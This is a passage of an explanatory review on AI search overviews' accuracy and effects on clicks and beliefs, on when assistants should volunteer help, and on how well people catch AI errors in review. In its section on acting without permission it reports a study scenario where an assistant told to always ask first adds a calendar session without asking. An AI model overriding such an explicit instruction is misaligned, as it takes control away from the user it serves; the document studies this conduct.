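An unsupported claim may still be true. One overview said that the ticket seller AXS sold tickets for the Coachella music festival, which could be right even though none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. Claims that a cited page contradicts are more worrying. Another overview described Artemis II, a crewed space mission, as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. The audit would also count a false claim as supported if it matched a source that was wrong.

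The 11.0% is probably too high as a measure of unfaithful summaries. The researchers' program did not read videos or social media posts, even when an overview cited them. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Cited weather pages had also often changed before the program read them, so a temperature that was right when the overview gave it could be counted as unsupported. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather, counted as supported. The 5.3% still includes some claims whose cited pages had changed, so the true share could be even lower.

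#### A test of accuracy

Several outlets have reported that overviews are right about nine times in ten, but their figures all come from one test that the AI start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. The newspaper published the results by early April 2026. The Decoder reports that Oumi entered 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions with known answers, in October and again in February, after Google had upgraded the model. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land.

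Over the same months, the answers became harder to check. The Times, in text reproduced in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, calls an answer "ungrounded" if the linked websites don't completely support it. The Decoder reports that 37% of correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February. The following breakdown combines these figures with the accuracy rates.

| Overviews in Oumi's test | October 2025 | February 2026 |
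|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

The table shows that even if every wrong answer in February was also unsupported, about 85% of the unsupported answers were correct. A searcher who opens the links and finds no confirmation has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right and needs to look elsewhere.

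Oumi's 56% and the audit's 11.0% are not directly comparable, because Oumi judged each answer as a whole, while Xu and colleagues judged each claim separately. In the audit, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's result even though the searches were very different.

Google told reporters that the test had "serious holes". Its quiz-like questions are not a sample of what people search for, so the everyday error rate could be higher or lower than 9%. Estimates of total errors are even less certain. Search Engine Land suggests that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong, based on more than 5 trillion Google searches a year. A 9% error rate would produce about 51 million errors an hour if every search had an overview, but between 7 and 22 million if overviews appear on 13.7% to 42% of searches.

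#### Health summaries

Leaving out context can make a summary dangerous even if each number in it is correct. Gregory (2026) reported in the Guardian article *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that overviews were giving people misleading information about liver function tests. Searchers who asked for the normal range got numbers that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with those numbers and wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

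Google defended overviews in general as "helpful" and "reliable". It removed them for specific liver-test queries, but said it doesn't comment on individual removals and prefers to make broad improvements. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that Google said it acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, and that slightly reworded versions of the same queries could still bring up an overview. (Whether a search company is liable for what its overviews state is a separate question, on which a Munich court has ruled.)

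The audit seems to support Google here, since 95% of health claims were supported, the highest share of any category. But it covered only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, and few people's questions about their own blood tests are likely to trend. It also measured whether claims matched the cited pages, so an overview could pass by correctly copying a range from a laboratory's website and still mislead a patient to whom the range doesn't apply. A doctor who reviewed the summaries beforehand might have noticed the missing context that journalists found after the summaries were public.

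### Fewer visits to other websites

People visit fewer websites when an overview appears. The best evidence is Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which 1,065 Americans used a Chrome extension on their computers for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 saw Google's AI Mode, in which a chatbot replaces the usual results page.

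| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search when the overview was at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search when it was lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The April 2026 version of the paper put the fall in clicks at 38% and the rise in searches without a click at 33%. PPC Land reports that the June 2026 version gives 39.8% and 34.5%. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Because those searches were unaffected, clicks across all searches fell less, by about 19% in the April version.

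Overviews lower down the page had no effect on clicks, so moving them down might let Google keep them without taking traffic from other websites. This isn't certain, because Google chose the positions and may place overviews lower for searches where people would click through anyway.

Removing the overviews didn't measurably change how satisfied people were with Google, how they rated the quality of its information or how easy they found it to use. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. After two weeks, trust in AI-generated information was also about the same in both groups.

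People were much less content in AI Mode. They rated their searches as less satisfying, many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed presumably minded it least, so the ratings probably understate how much people disliked it. However, these people were forced to switch to an unfamiliar product, and people who choose AI Mode may well like it.

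Google has defended overviews by claiming they send websites higher-quality visits. Agarwal and Sen, writing in ProMarket, report no sign of this. People who clicked through stayed about as long and left as quickly in both groups. Only about 8% of clicks came from links inside overviews.

#### Browsing records

An earlier Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), supports this with browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% of visits, compared with 16% without one).

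These differences can't be attributed to overviews alone, because overviews were not assigned to searches at random. Google shows overviews more often for questions, and someone who asks a question may need only a short answer. The difference in clicks remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits, but other differences between searches could still contribute. The researchers also collected the result pages in April, so a page might have gained or lost its overview since the original search.

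The gap in the Pew data is a little larger than in the experiment (47% fewer clicks, compared with about 40%), as one would expect if overviews tend to appear on searches where people click less anyway. The overall click rates can't be compared directly because Chapekis and colleagues counted only a person's next step after each visit to a results page, while Agarwal and Sen counted all outside clicks from a search.

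#### A newspaper's own AI answers

People can click less per search without reading less. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised test of 37,561 readers on the Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. All of them searched the newspaper's archive, and 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles.

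These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles in total. After a search, they were 21 percentage points less likely to click on an ordinary result next, 14 points more likely to open an article cited in the answer, and 11 points more likely to search again. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit.

Google's users did not search more when they had overviews, and they rarely opened the cited pages. The difference may arise because people who search a newspaper's archive have usually come to read articles, while many Google searches are for a single fact. A newspaper also benefits from any further searches on its own site, whereas another search on Google may never lead to a publisher.

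Lee and colleagues also report that readers consumed 82% more information and a wider range of topics, but the researchers counted an AI answer as consumed if it appeared on the screen. The share of readers reached by the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55% on this measure, but fell slightly, to 35%, when only opened articles counted. The test is good evidence that AI answers can lead people to search more, but it doesn't establish that they learned more.

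### What searchers come to believe

Clicks are weak evidence of whether a searcher believed the summary or whether the summary was right. Two experiments used imitation search pages to measure beliefs more directly.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. People's opinions moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear shift. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page changed opinions slightly more than one in the middle.

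In several comparisons, summaries had more influence on people who trusted AI more, and summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue. The experiment tested whether people's views moved towards the summary, but not whether their views became more accurate. It also included no summaries written by a person, so a one-sided paragraph from any author might have had the same effect.

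In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people searched for whether a medical treatment works, such as melatonin for jet lag. The questions had established answers. One group saw ordinary links, and another also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer when someone searched for the question directly. A third group had the same overview and a chatbot that taught them how to check sources without answering the question. The chatbot did not significantly improve people's answers, partly because time spent chatting left less time to look through the results. Advice on checking may therefore do little to protect people from a wrong overview, at least over a few minutes.

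Neither experiment can show whether Google's real overviews leave people better or worse informed, because the researchers controlled the summaries' content and accuracy. The field studies observed real behaviour but didn't record which answers were correct, so they can't measure overreliance or underreliance. A stronger test would hide overviews from some people at random, as Agarwal and Sen did, and then ask everyone factual questions about what they had searched for.

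### Whether people are better off with unasked answers

Convenience is the main argument for overviews. Someone who wants the year a film came out doesn't need to open a web page, and the experiment suggests that many searches are like this. Even with overviews hidden, 54% of the searches that would have triggered one ended without a click to another website. Some of the clicks lost to overviews also wouldn't have been used to check an answer, because people who see no overview usually open the first page to find the answer.

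If 9% of overviews are wrong, it is sensible for readers not to check them for most trivia, but not for a question about a blood test. Oumi's results also suggest that opening the links often wouldn't show whether an overview is right.

People who lost their AI overviews didn't find searching harder, which suggests that the overviews don't save much effort. The same result counts against critics of the overviews, because people who kept them were no less satisfied, although satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

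Critics also object that searchers didn't ask for an AI answer. Someone who opens a chatbot has decided to consult an AI system and can bear in mind that it makes mistakes, but a searcher sees the summary before the other results and may not notice that AI wrote it. Google warns under its AI answers that they may include mistakes, although experiments on disclaimers give little reason to expect the warning to have much effect.

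An overview can also repeat the same mistake to everyone who searches for the same thing, whereas people who see ten links read different pages, so a mistake on one page misleads only some of them. It may also give one source's answer without mentioning that other sources disagree. In one case from the audit, the cited pages gave different years for a film's release, and the overview stated one of them as fact.

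Overviews are easiest to defend for simple facts, where mistakes do little harm and people would rarely have checked anyway. Yet Google shows them more often for "how" and "why" questions than for "who" questions. A summary can save more reading on an open-ended question, but the searcher is also less likely to notice what it leaves out.

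## When an assistant should volunteer help

An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar or earlier messages has far more chances than a search engine to offer help unasked, and to be a nuisance by doing so. Its designers have to balance the risk of staying silent when the person would have welcomed help against the risk of interrupting when they wouldn't.

### A threshold for speaking

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a rule for when an assistant should volunteer help, using LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut examined each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to check the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

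The rule compares four outcomes, since the person either wants help or doesn't, and the assistant either gives it or doesn't. Let B be the benefit of giving help that the person wants, compared with staying silent. Let C be the cost of giving help that they don't want, again compared with silence. If the person wants help with probability p, helping unasked gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. The gain is larger when p is greater than C/(B + C). (Horvitz gives each outcome its own value, and B and C are the differences between those values.)

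Suppose B is 4 and C is 6. The threshold is then 6/10, so the assistant should help only if the chance that the person wants help is above 60%. On average, helping gains 1 point when that chance is 70% and loses 1 point when it is 50%.

The threshold depends on the person's situation. An interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, and if C doubles to 12, the threshold rises to 75%. Horvitz also notes that missing a chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If that raises B from 4 to 9 while C stays at 6, the threshold falls to 40%. Someone rushing to meet a deadline is often both hurried and absorbed. With B at 9 and C at 12, the threshold is 57%, close to the original 60%, so knowing that a person is busy may not be enough to decide whether to interrupt them.

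This calculation assumes that the help is correct. Suppose instead that 10% of it is wrong, the person accepts it anyway, and each mistake leaves the person 6 points worse off. The average benefit of wanted help falls from 4 to 3, and the threshold rises to 67%. If 40% of the help is wrong, the average benefit is zero and the assistant should never volunteer help, however sure it is that the person wants it.

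### Asking first

Asking whether the person wants help usually does less harm than giving unwanted help, but it is worth less than immediately giving help the person wants. Suppose a question takes 1 point of the person's attention, whatever the answer. The table shows the average gain over staying silent when B is 4 and C is 6.

| Chance that the person wants help | Ask first | Help at once |
|---|---|---|
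| 20% | −0.2 | −4.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Silence is best below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 83%, and helping at once is best above 83%. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 60%. Asking has its largest advantage over the alternatives at 60%, where silence and immediate help are equally good.

The range in which asking is best shrinks as questions become more annoying. In this example, it disappears once the annoyance reaches 2.4 points. An assistant that asks permission for every small thing can therefore be worse than one that never asks.

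People also ignore questions. LookOut withdrew its offer after a while, waiting longer if it had estimated a high chance that the user wanted help. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's calculation leaves out the harm from waiting for a reply that may not come in time. Treating silence as a "no" does little harm when the offer concerns a calendar but could do a lot when the offer is a warning.

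Timing also matters, because an offer that interrupts someone's reading may be welcome a few seconds later. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on an email before opening the calendar, and found that people needed more time with longer messages. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with those messages.

### Studies of proactive assistants

A proactive assistant offers help or does work that nobody has requested. Researchers have recently built several with language models. One of them, PEARL, helps players of a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. By default it had no threshold for when to offer help, and responded each time a player added a new link to the board. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) had ten people with computer science degrees play one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions.

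Four of the ten players complained about interruptions, and at least five minimised or abandoned PEARL. One player said it commented on every update, even unfinished ones. The complaints about interruptions were rarely about content, and several of the same players valued PEARL's explanations when they went looking for them. However, three players found the answers generic or repetitive. The study had no version of PEARL that gave help only on request, so it can't show how much of the players' frustration came from the interruptions.

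Waiting for people to ask for help also has a drawback, because many never do. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) cite research in which often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used optional explanations of the questions. Their own system used mouse movements and changes in the skin's electrical conductance to try to detect when someone was struggling. The 32 participants, recruited at a university, answered general-knowledge questions in blocks of 20. In one block, the system offered help when it detected signs of difficulty. In another, the researchers reversed this so that the offers came at the wrong times, and in a third the timing was random.

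| | Well timed | Random | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers of help per block | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Share of offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Times people wanted help but the system missed it | 21% | 43% | 44% |

People scored 7 to 11 points higher in the well-timed block than in the blocks with the other two timings. This is a fairer comparison than the paper's headline gain of 21 points, which is measured against an opening block used to calibrate the system, where people got 41% right. The amount of help may also have contributed to the smaller gain, because people accepted almost ten offers in the well-timed block and only six or seven in the other two.

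The system also learned to predict when people felt they needed help, which isn't the same as when they were wrong. Most participants said they accepted or declined offers based on how sure they felt. Someone confident in a wrong answer would report no need for help and would probably decline it, even though they have the most to gain from it.

#### Help that waits until morning

An assistant can also do the work quietly and present it later. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people familiar with language models to judge written scenarios about an assistant. Participants were willing to accept its help 26.7% of the time when the help was correct but competed with work in progress, and 97.8% of the time when the assistant worked overnight and left something that needed correcting in the morning.

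Those two situations differ in more than timing, because in the first the assistant also used resources the person needed. In another scenario without that difference, the immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, but participants still preferred the overnight version 64.4% of the time. People seem willing to accept later, and sometimes worse, help to protect their concentration.

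#### Acting without permission

The same participants read logs of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. In one scenario, someone taking a language class tells the assistant to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. The assistant asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and then tells the user. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything.

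In logs where the assistant respected the person's wishes, overstepped once and then behaved properly again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action as appropriate (4.71). Across all the logs, trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the assistant began to overstep and rose by 1.27 when it stopped.

Unlike the mistakes of the always-wrong advisers, which people often had no way of discovering, the assistant's overstepping was in plain view.

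The finding suggests that C should include the damage a misjudged intervention does to later offers. Suppose an intrusion does 6 points of harm now and lowers the value of each of the next ten offers by 0.2 points. C then rises from 6 to 8, and with B at 4, the threshold rises from 60% to 67%.

However, the result applies more to taking action than to making suggestions. The assistant in the language-class scenario broke an explicit instruction, which is worse than making an unwanted suggestion. The participants were also reading about someone else's calendar, and the logs ended after a week. Trust might recover further over a month of good behaviour, as one participant's comment implied.

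#### How small the samples are

The most favourable result comes from *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested an assistant that runs on augmented-reality glasses and a phone. The assistant uses video, sound, motion and location to guess what the wearer needs, such as the time of the next bus as they approach a stop. In a trial with 20 people, 17 (85%) were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of the public, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Four out of ten players complained about PEARL's interruptions, and the equivalent range for that result is about 12% to 74%.

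These four studies had 92 participants in total, many of them students or people who already knew the technology well. They are good for finding problems, such as help that arrives in the middle of an unfinished move, but they can't establish how common those problems are. Satisfaction in a short trial also doesn't show that people would still want the help after months of using it.

### Clarifying questions

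Chatbots increasingly ask a question or two before they answer. *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search* (2022) distinguishes this kind of initiative, meant to clarify what the user wants, from suggestions that would change the user's goal. A clarifying question is less intrusive because the user supplies the missing information and keeps control of the task.

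Asking people about their preferences first can make them less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot to plan three everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Each task had three firm requirements. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the chatbot's plan, and the other half saw a plan straight away. One of the three plans met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The chatbot asked whether the person would rather install it themselves, then recommended a lock that fit their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

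| | Plan straight away | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for sound and flawed plans, so the questions did not make people better at telling them apart. Acceptance rose partly because the chatbot knew only the second group's preferences. It chose at random for the first group, so people in that group had more reason to ask for changes even when a plan met every requirement. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't count every rejected sound plan as underreliance.

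Comparing plans within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence. These people accepted 60% of plans when the flaw concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. They also pointed out the flaw less often in the first case (23% against 37%). People who got no questions accepted 39% of flawed plans, which is close to 43%, so nearly all the extra acceptance came from flaws in topics the chatbot had asked about. People apparently assumed that because the chatbot had attended to their preference, it had dealt with the whole topic.

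Whether asking questions is worthwhile depends on how often the plans are flawed. In this experiment, two thirds were. If only one in ten were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, asking questions would lead people to accept 13.5 more sound plans and 1.3 more flawed ones per 100 plans. That would be worthwhile unless accepting a flawed plan does more than ten times as much harm as needlessly revising a sound one. The experiment fixed the number of flaws in advance, but in ordinary use the answers could also help a chatbot avoid some mistakes.

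The result adds another drawback of asking to Horvitz's rule. Besides taking a few seconds to answer, a question makes people read the reply less closely. A chatbot could offset this by listing the user's firm requirements beside its plan and showing how the plan meets each one, although a false claim that the plan meets the user's deadline would then be even more persuasive.

### What developers tell their models to do

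Some AI companies write down how their models should behave, including what information to volunteer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how it wants models to follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. The 27 October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects, and giving users the information they need to make informed decisions.

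A model sometimes has to mention a risk without being asked, because users can't weigh a risk they have never heard of. Controlling side effects matters more for actions than for answers. It is a reason to ask before doing something hard to undo, such as sending an email, but matters less for a draft that the user can delete.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Correcting a premise is a form of volunteering help, since someone who asks why a company went bankrupt hasn't asked whether it did. The case for correcting it is usually strong, because an answer that accepts a false premise is at best useless, while an unnecessary correction adds only a sentence to read.

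A model that volunteers a correction may itself be mistaken. If it learned from text up to a certain date, it could "correct" a user who has read this morning's news. Admitting uncertainty then serves the same purpose as asking first does in Horvitz's rule. "I have no record of that bankruptcy" alerts a user who is wrong and does little harm to one who is right, whereas "That company never went bankrupt" could mislead the user who is right. The hedge is less forceful, so the direct correction is better when the model has very good grounds for it.

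Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow such documents, quotes the company's aim that Claude be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Such broad aims can conflict over whether to volunteer information. An honest model must avoid false answers, but it can give a true answer that leaves out what the user most needs to know. Including that information would be more helpful, unless the extra material buries the answer. A specific instruction about false premises is easier to test than a general aim, but a general aim also covers situations nobody wrote a rule for. With either, the model still has to judge how likely the user is to want the information.

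A written norm describes a goal, and models may fall short of it. Oh and colleagues tested nine models with simulated users who differed in how far they wanted an assistant to go, from preparing material in the background to suggesting changes or making them. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time, and the other models managed between 39% and 51%. (The main tests switched off the models' extended reasoning, but more reasoning didn't help the one model the researchers tried it with.)

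When the researchers had other language models judge how trustworthy the assistants were, the ratings mostly followed the quality of the work. These AI judges were fairly tolerant of assistants that went too far or not far enough, but the human participants were not. A developer who relies on AI judges to test a proactive assistant could therefore miss the behaviour that most reduces people's trust in it.

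### A question about a dose

A user might mention a daily prescription early in a conversation and later ask only how much of an over-the-counter painkiller an adult can take. The model has the correct figure, but it also detects that the two medicines are dangerous together.

The figure alone would be correct but could still do serious harm. Anyone who asks how much of a medicine to take is assuming that it is safe for them, and a reply that gives only a number seems to confirm this. A model that didn't mention the combination would, in effect, leave that false assumption uncorrected.

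If a needless warning causes 1 point of irritation and a needed one prevents 1,000 points of harm, a warning is worth giving when its chance of preventing harm exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A warning prevents harm only if the danger applies to this user, they don't already know about it, and they would act on the warning. If the model estimated these chances at 50%, 30% and 50%, and they were independent, the warning would have a 7.5% chance of preventing harm. That is about 75 times the threshold, even though the warning would probably be unnecessary.

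Intrusion can do much more harm than a moment's irritation. A frightened user might stop taking the prescription, which could be more dangerous than taking the painkiller. If that possibility raised C to 50, the threshold would be 4.8%, and the decision to speak would be much closer. The model could lower C again by wording its warning carefully, advising the user not to take the painkiller until they have spoken to a pharmacist or doctor, and to keep taking the prescription in the meantime.

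If a model applied the 0.1% threshold to every medical question, it would add warnings to nearly all its answers, and people would stop reading them. Suppose each needless warning makes the user 1 percentage point less likely to heed a later one that would prevent 1,000 points of harm. That adds 10 points to C and raises the threshold to 1.1%. The warning about these two medicines still passes easily, but a warning about a remote side effect may not. The warning about the two medicines is also more useful than a general disclaimer because it names the user's own prescription.

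Once the model has identified a dangerous interaction, it would be better to give the warning at the start of the answer, before any figure, than to ask first. "Would you like to hear about interactions?" sounds optional, and a user who already has the dose may close the window without replying. A question is useful when the user hasn't said what else they take. The user can answer "Are you taking any other medicines?" in a few seconds, and the reply could reveal an unnoticed danger.

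The case for a warning is weaker if the user says that their doctor knows about both medicines and has approved the combination. A warning is then much less likely to prevent harm, and repeating it in every reply would mostly irritate the user. Warnings are also more intrusive when spoken aloud than when shown on a phone screen, because a voice assistant that names someone's prescription in front of guests reveals something private. It could say that it has an important safety warning and send the details to the user's phone, as long as it doesn't read out the dose in the meantime.

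## How well people catch AI errors when they review answers

Human review can add errors as well as remove them, because reviewers sometimes change right answers into wrong ones. Whether review helps depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer corrects and how many of its right answers the reviewer makes wrong.

### The error rate after review

Let e be the AI system's error rate, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the spoil rate. After review, the remaining errors come from two places. The reviewer misses some of the system's own errors, which amount to e(1 − d) of all answers, and introduces new ones, which amount to (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

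e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table shows the result for a reviewer who catches half of all errors and spoils 3% of right answers.

| AI system's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

This reviewer removes almost a quarter of the errors when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but nearly doubles them when it is wrong 2% of the time.

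Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. This requires ed > (1 − e)f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right answers they spoil. The ratio of d to f must therefore exceed the number of right answers for every wrong one, which is 9 when the system is wrong 10% of the time, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. As systems improve, reviewers have to be more careful about changing answers to avoid doing harm. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer catches half its errors, they can spoil no more than about 0.5% of its right answers.

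The formula counts all errors equally, which is often unrealistic. A doctor might catch a missed emergency in one AI draft and add a harmless inaccuracy to another. If each error the reviewer in the table catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error they add, their review helps whenever the system is wrong more than 0.6% of the time, rather than more than 5.7%.

### Doctors who see faulty advice

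An experiment with mammograms allows a rough estimate of both rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To establish the product's credibility, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

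In the first two columns below, a correct reading after a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, and an incorrect reading after a right suggestion counts as a spoiled answer. The last two columns show the results of the formula.

| Radiologists' experience | Catch rate | Spoil rate | Error rate when 30% of suggestions are wrong | Review helps if suggestions are wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
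| Little | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% | 51% of the time |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% | 43% of the time |
| Extensive | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% | 28% of the time |

Only the most experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, and only by about a point. Some of the spoiled answers may have been only slightly wrong, since a reading one category away from the right one counts as incorrect. Even so, a high spoil rate matters, because at these rates, review by the most experienced group would raise a system's error rate from 5% to almost 20%.

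Doctors trained in the weaknesses of language models can still be misled by a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

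Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the errors must have lowered scores in those cases by more than the average suggests. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they got about 62% of the faulty ones right. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest did as well as the other group, those who consulted it got only about half of the faulty cases right. This is a rough estimate, and since every participant had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

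### Doctors who approve drafts

Doctors also miss errors in messages they are about to send to patients. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged, and only one doctor corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts.

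One draft described a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the error. Yet 75% of the doctors said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the doctors missed the error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, so at least 20% edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review could greatly overestimate how carefully its doctors check drafts.

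When 22% of drafts are faulty and the doctors catch 33% of the faulty ones, review is worthwhile if they introduce errors into fewer than about 10% of the good drafts. If only 2% of drafts were faulty, that limit would fall to about 0.7% at the same catch rate.

Doctors in real clinics seem much less willing to accept drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in other pilots, where clinicians had to edit almost every draft before sending it. This suggests that clinicians don't approve drafts automatically. But people may prefer drafts that read well, and some of those will contain errors that are hard to see.

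A real-world trial of PreA, a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care, also offers some reassurance that doctors don't copy AI output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had PreA's help and the notes of those who didn't. But the doctors may have ignored the chatbot, or its assessments may have matched what they would have written anyway. The comparison of notes doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

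### Reviewing for discrimination

Reviewers may leave a bad recommendation in place because it suits them, even if they know what is wrong with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The 1,411 participants were human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

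The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and generic systems, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they favoured men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to defer to it too readily. Advice can still shift people's decisions overall even if they often reject it.

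Money may also have influenced the professionals. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either system every time. The generic system also predicted performance more accurately than the other (about 91% against 85%, though the researchers had no separate data to test this on). Someone who followed it may have noticed the discrimination and put the payment first. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

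*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar where experts concluded that effective reviewers need the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A company that rewards reviewers for approving profitable decisions undermines those intentions, even if the reviewers are well trained.

### People with AI compared with either alone

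In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

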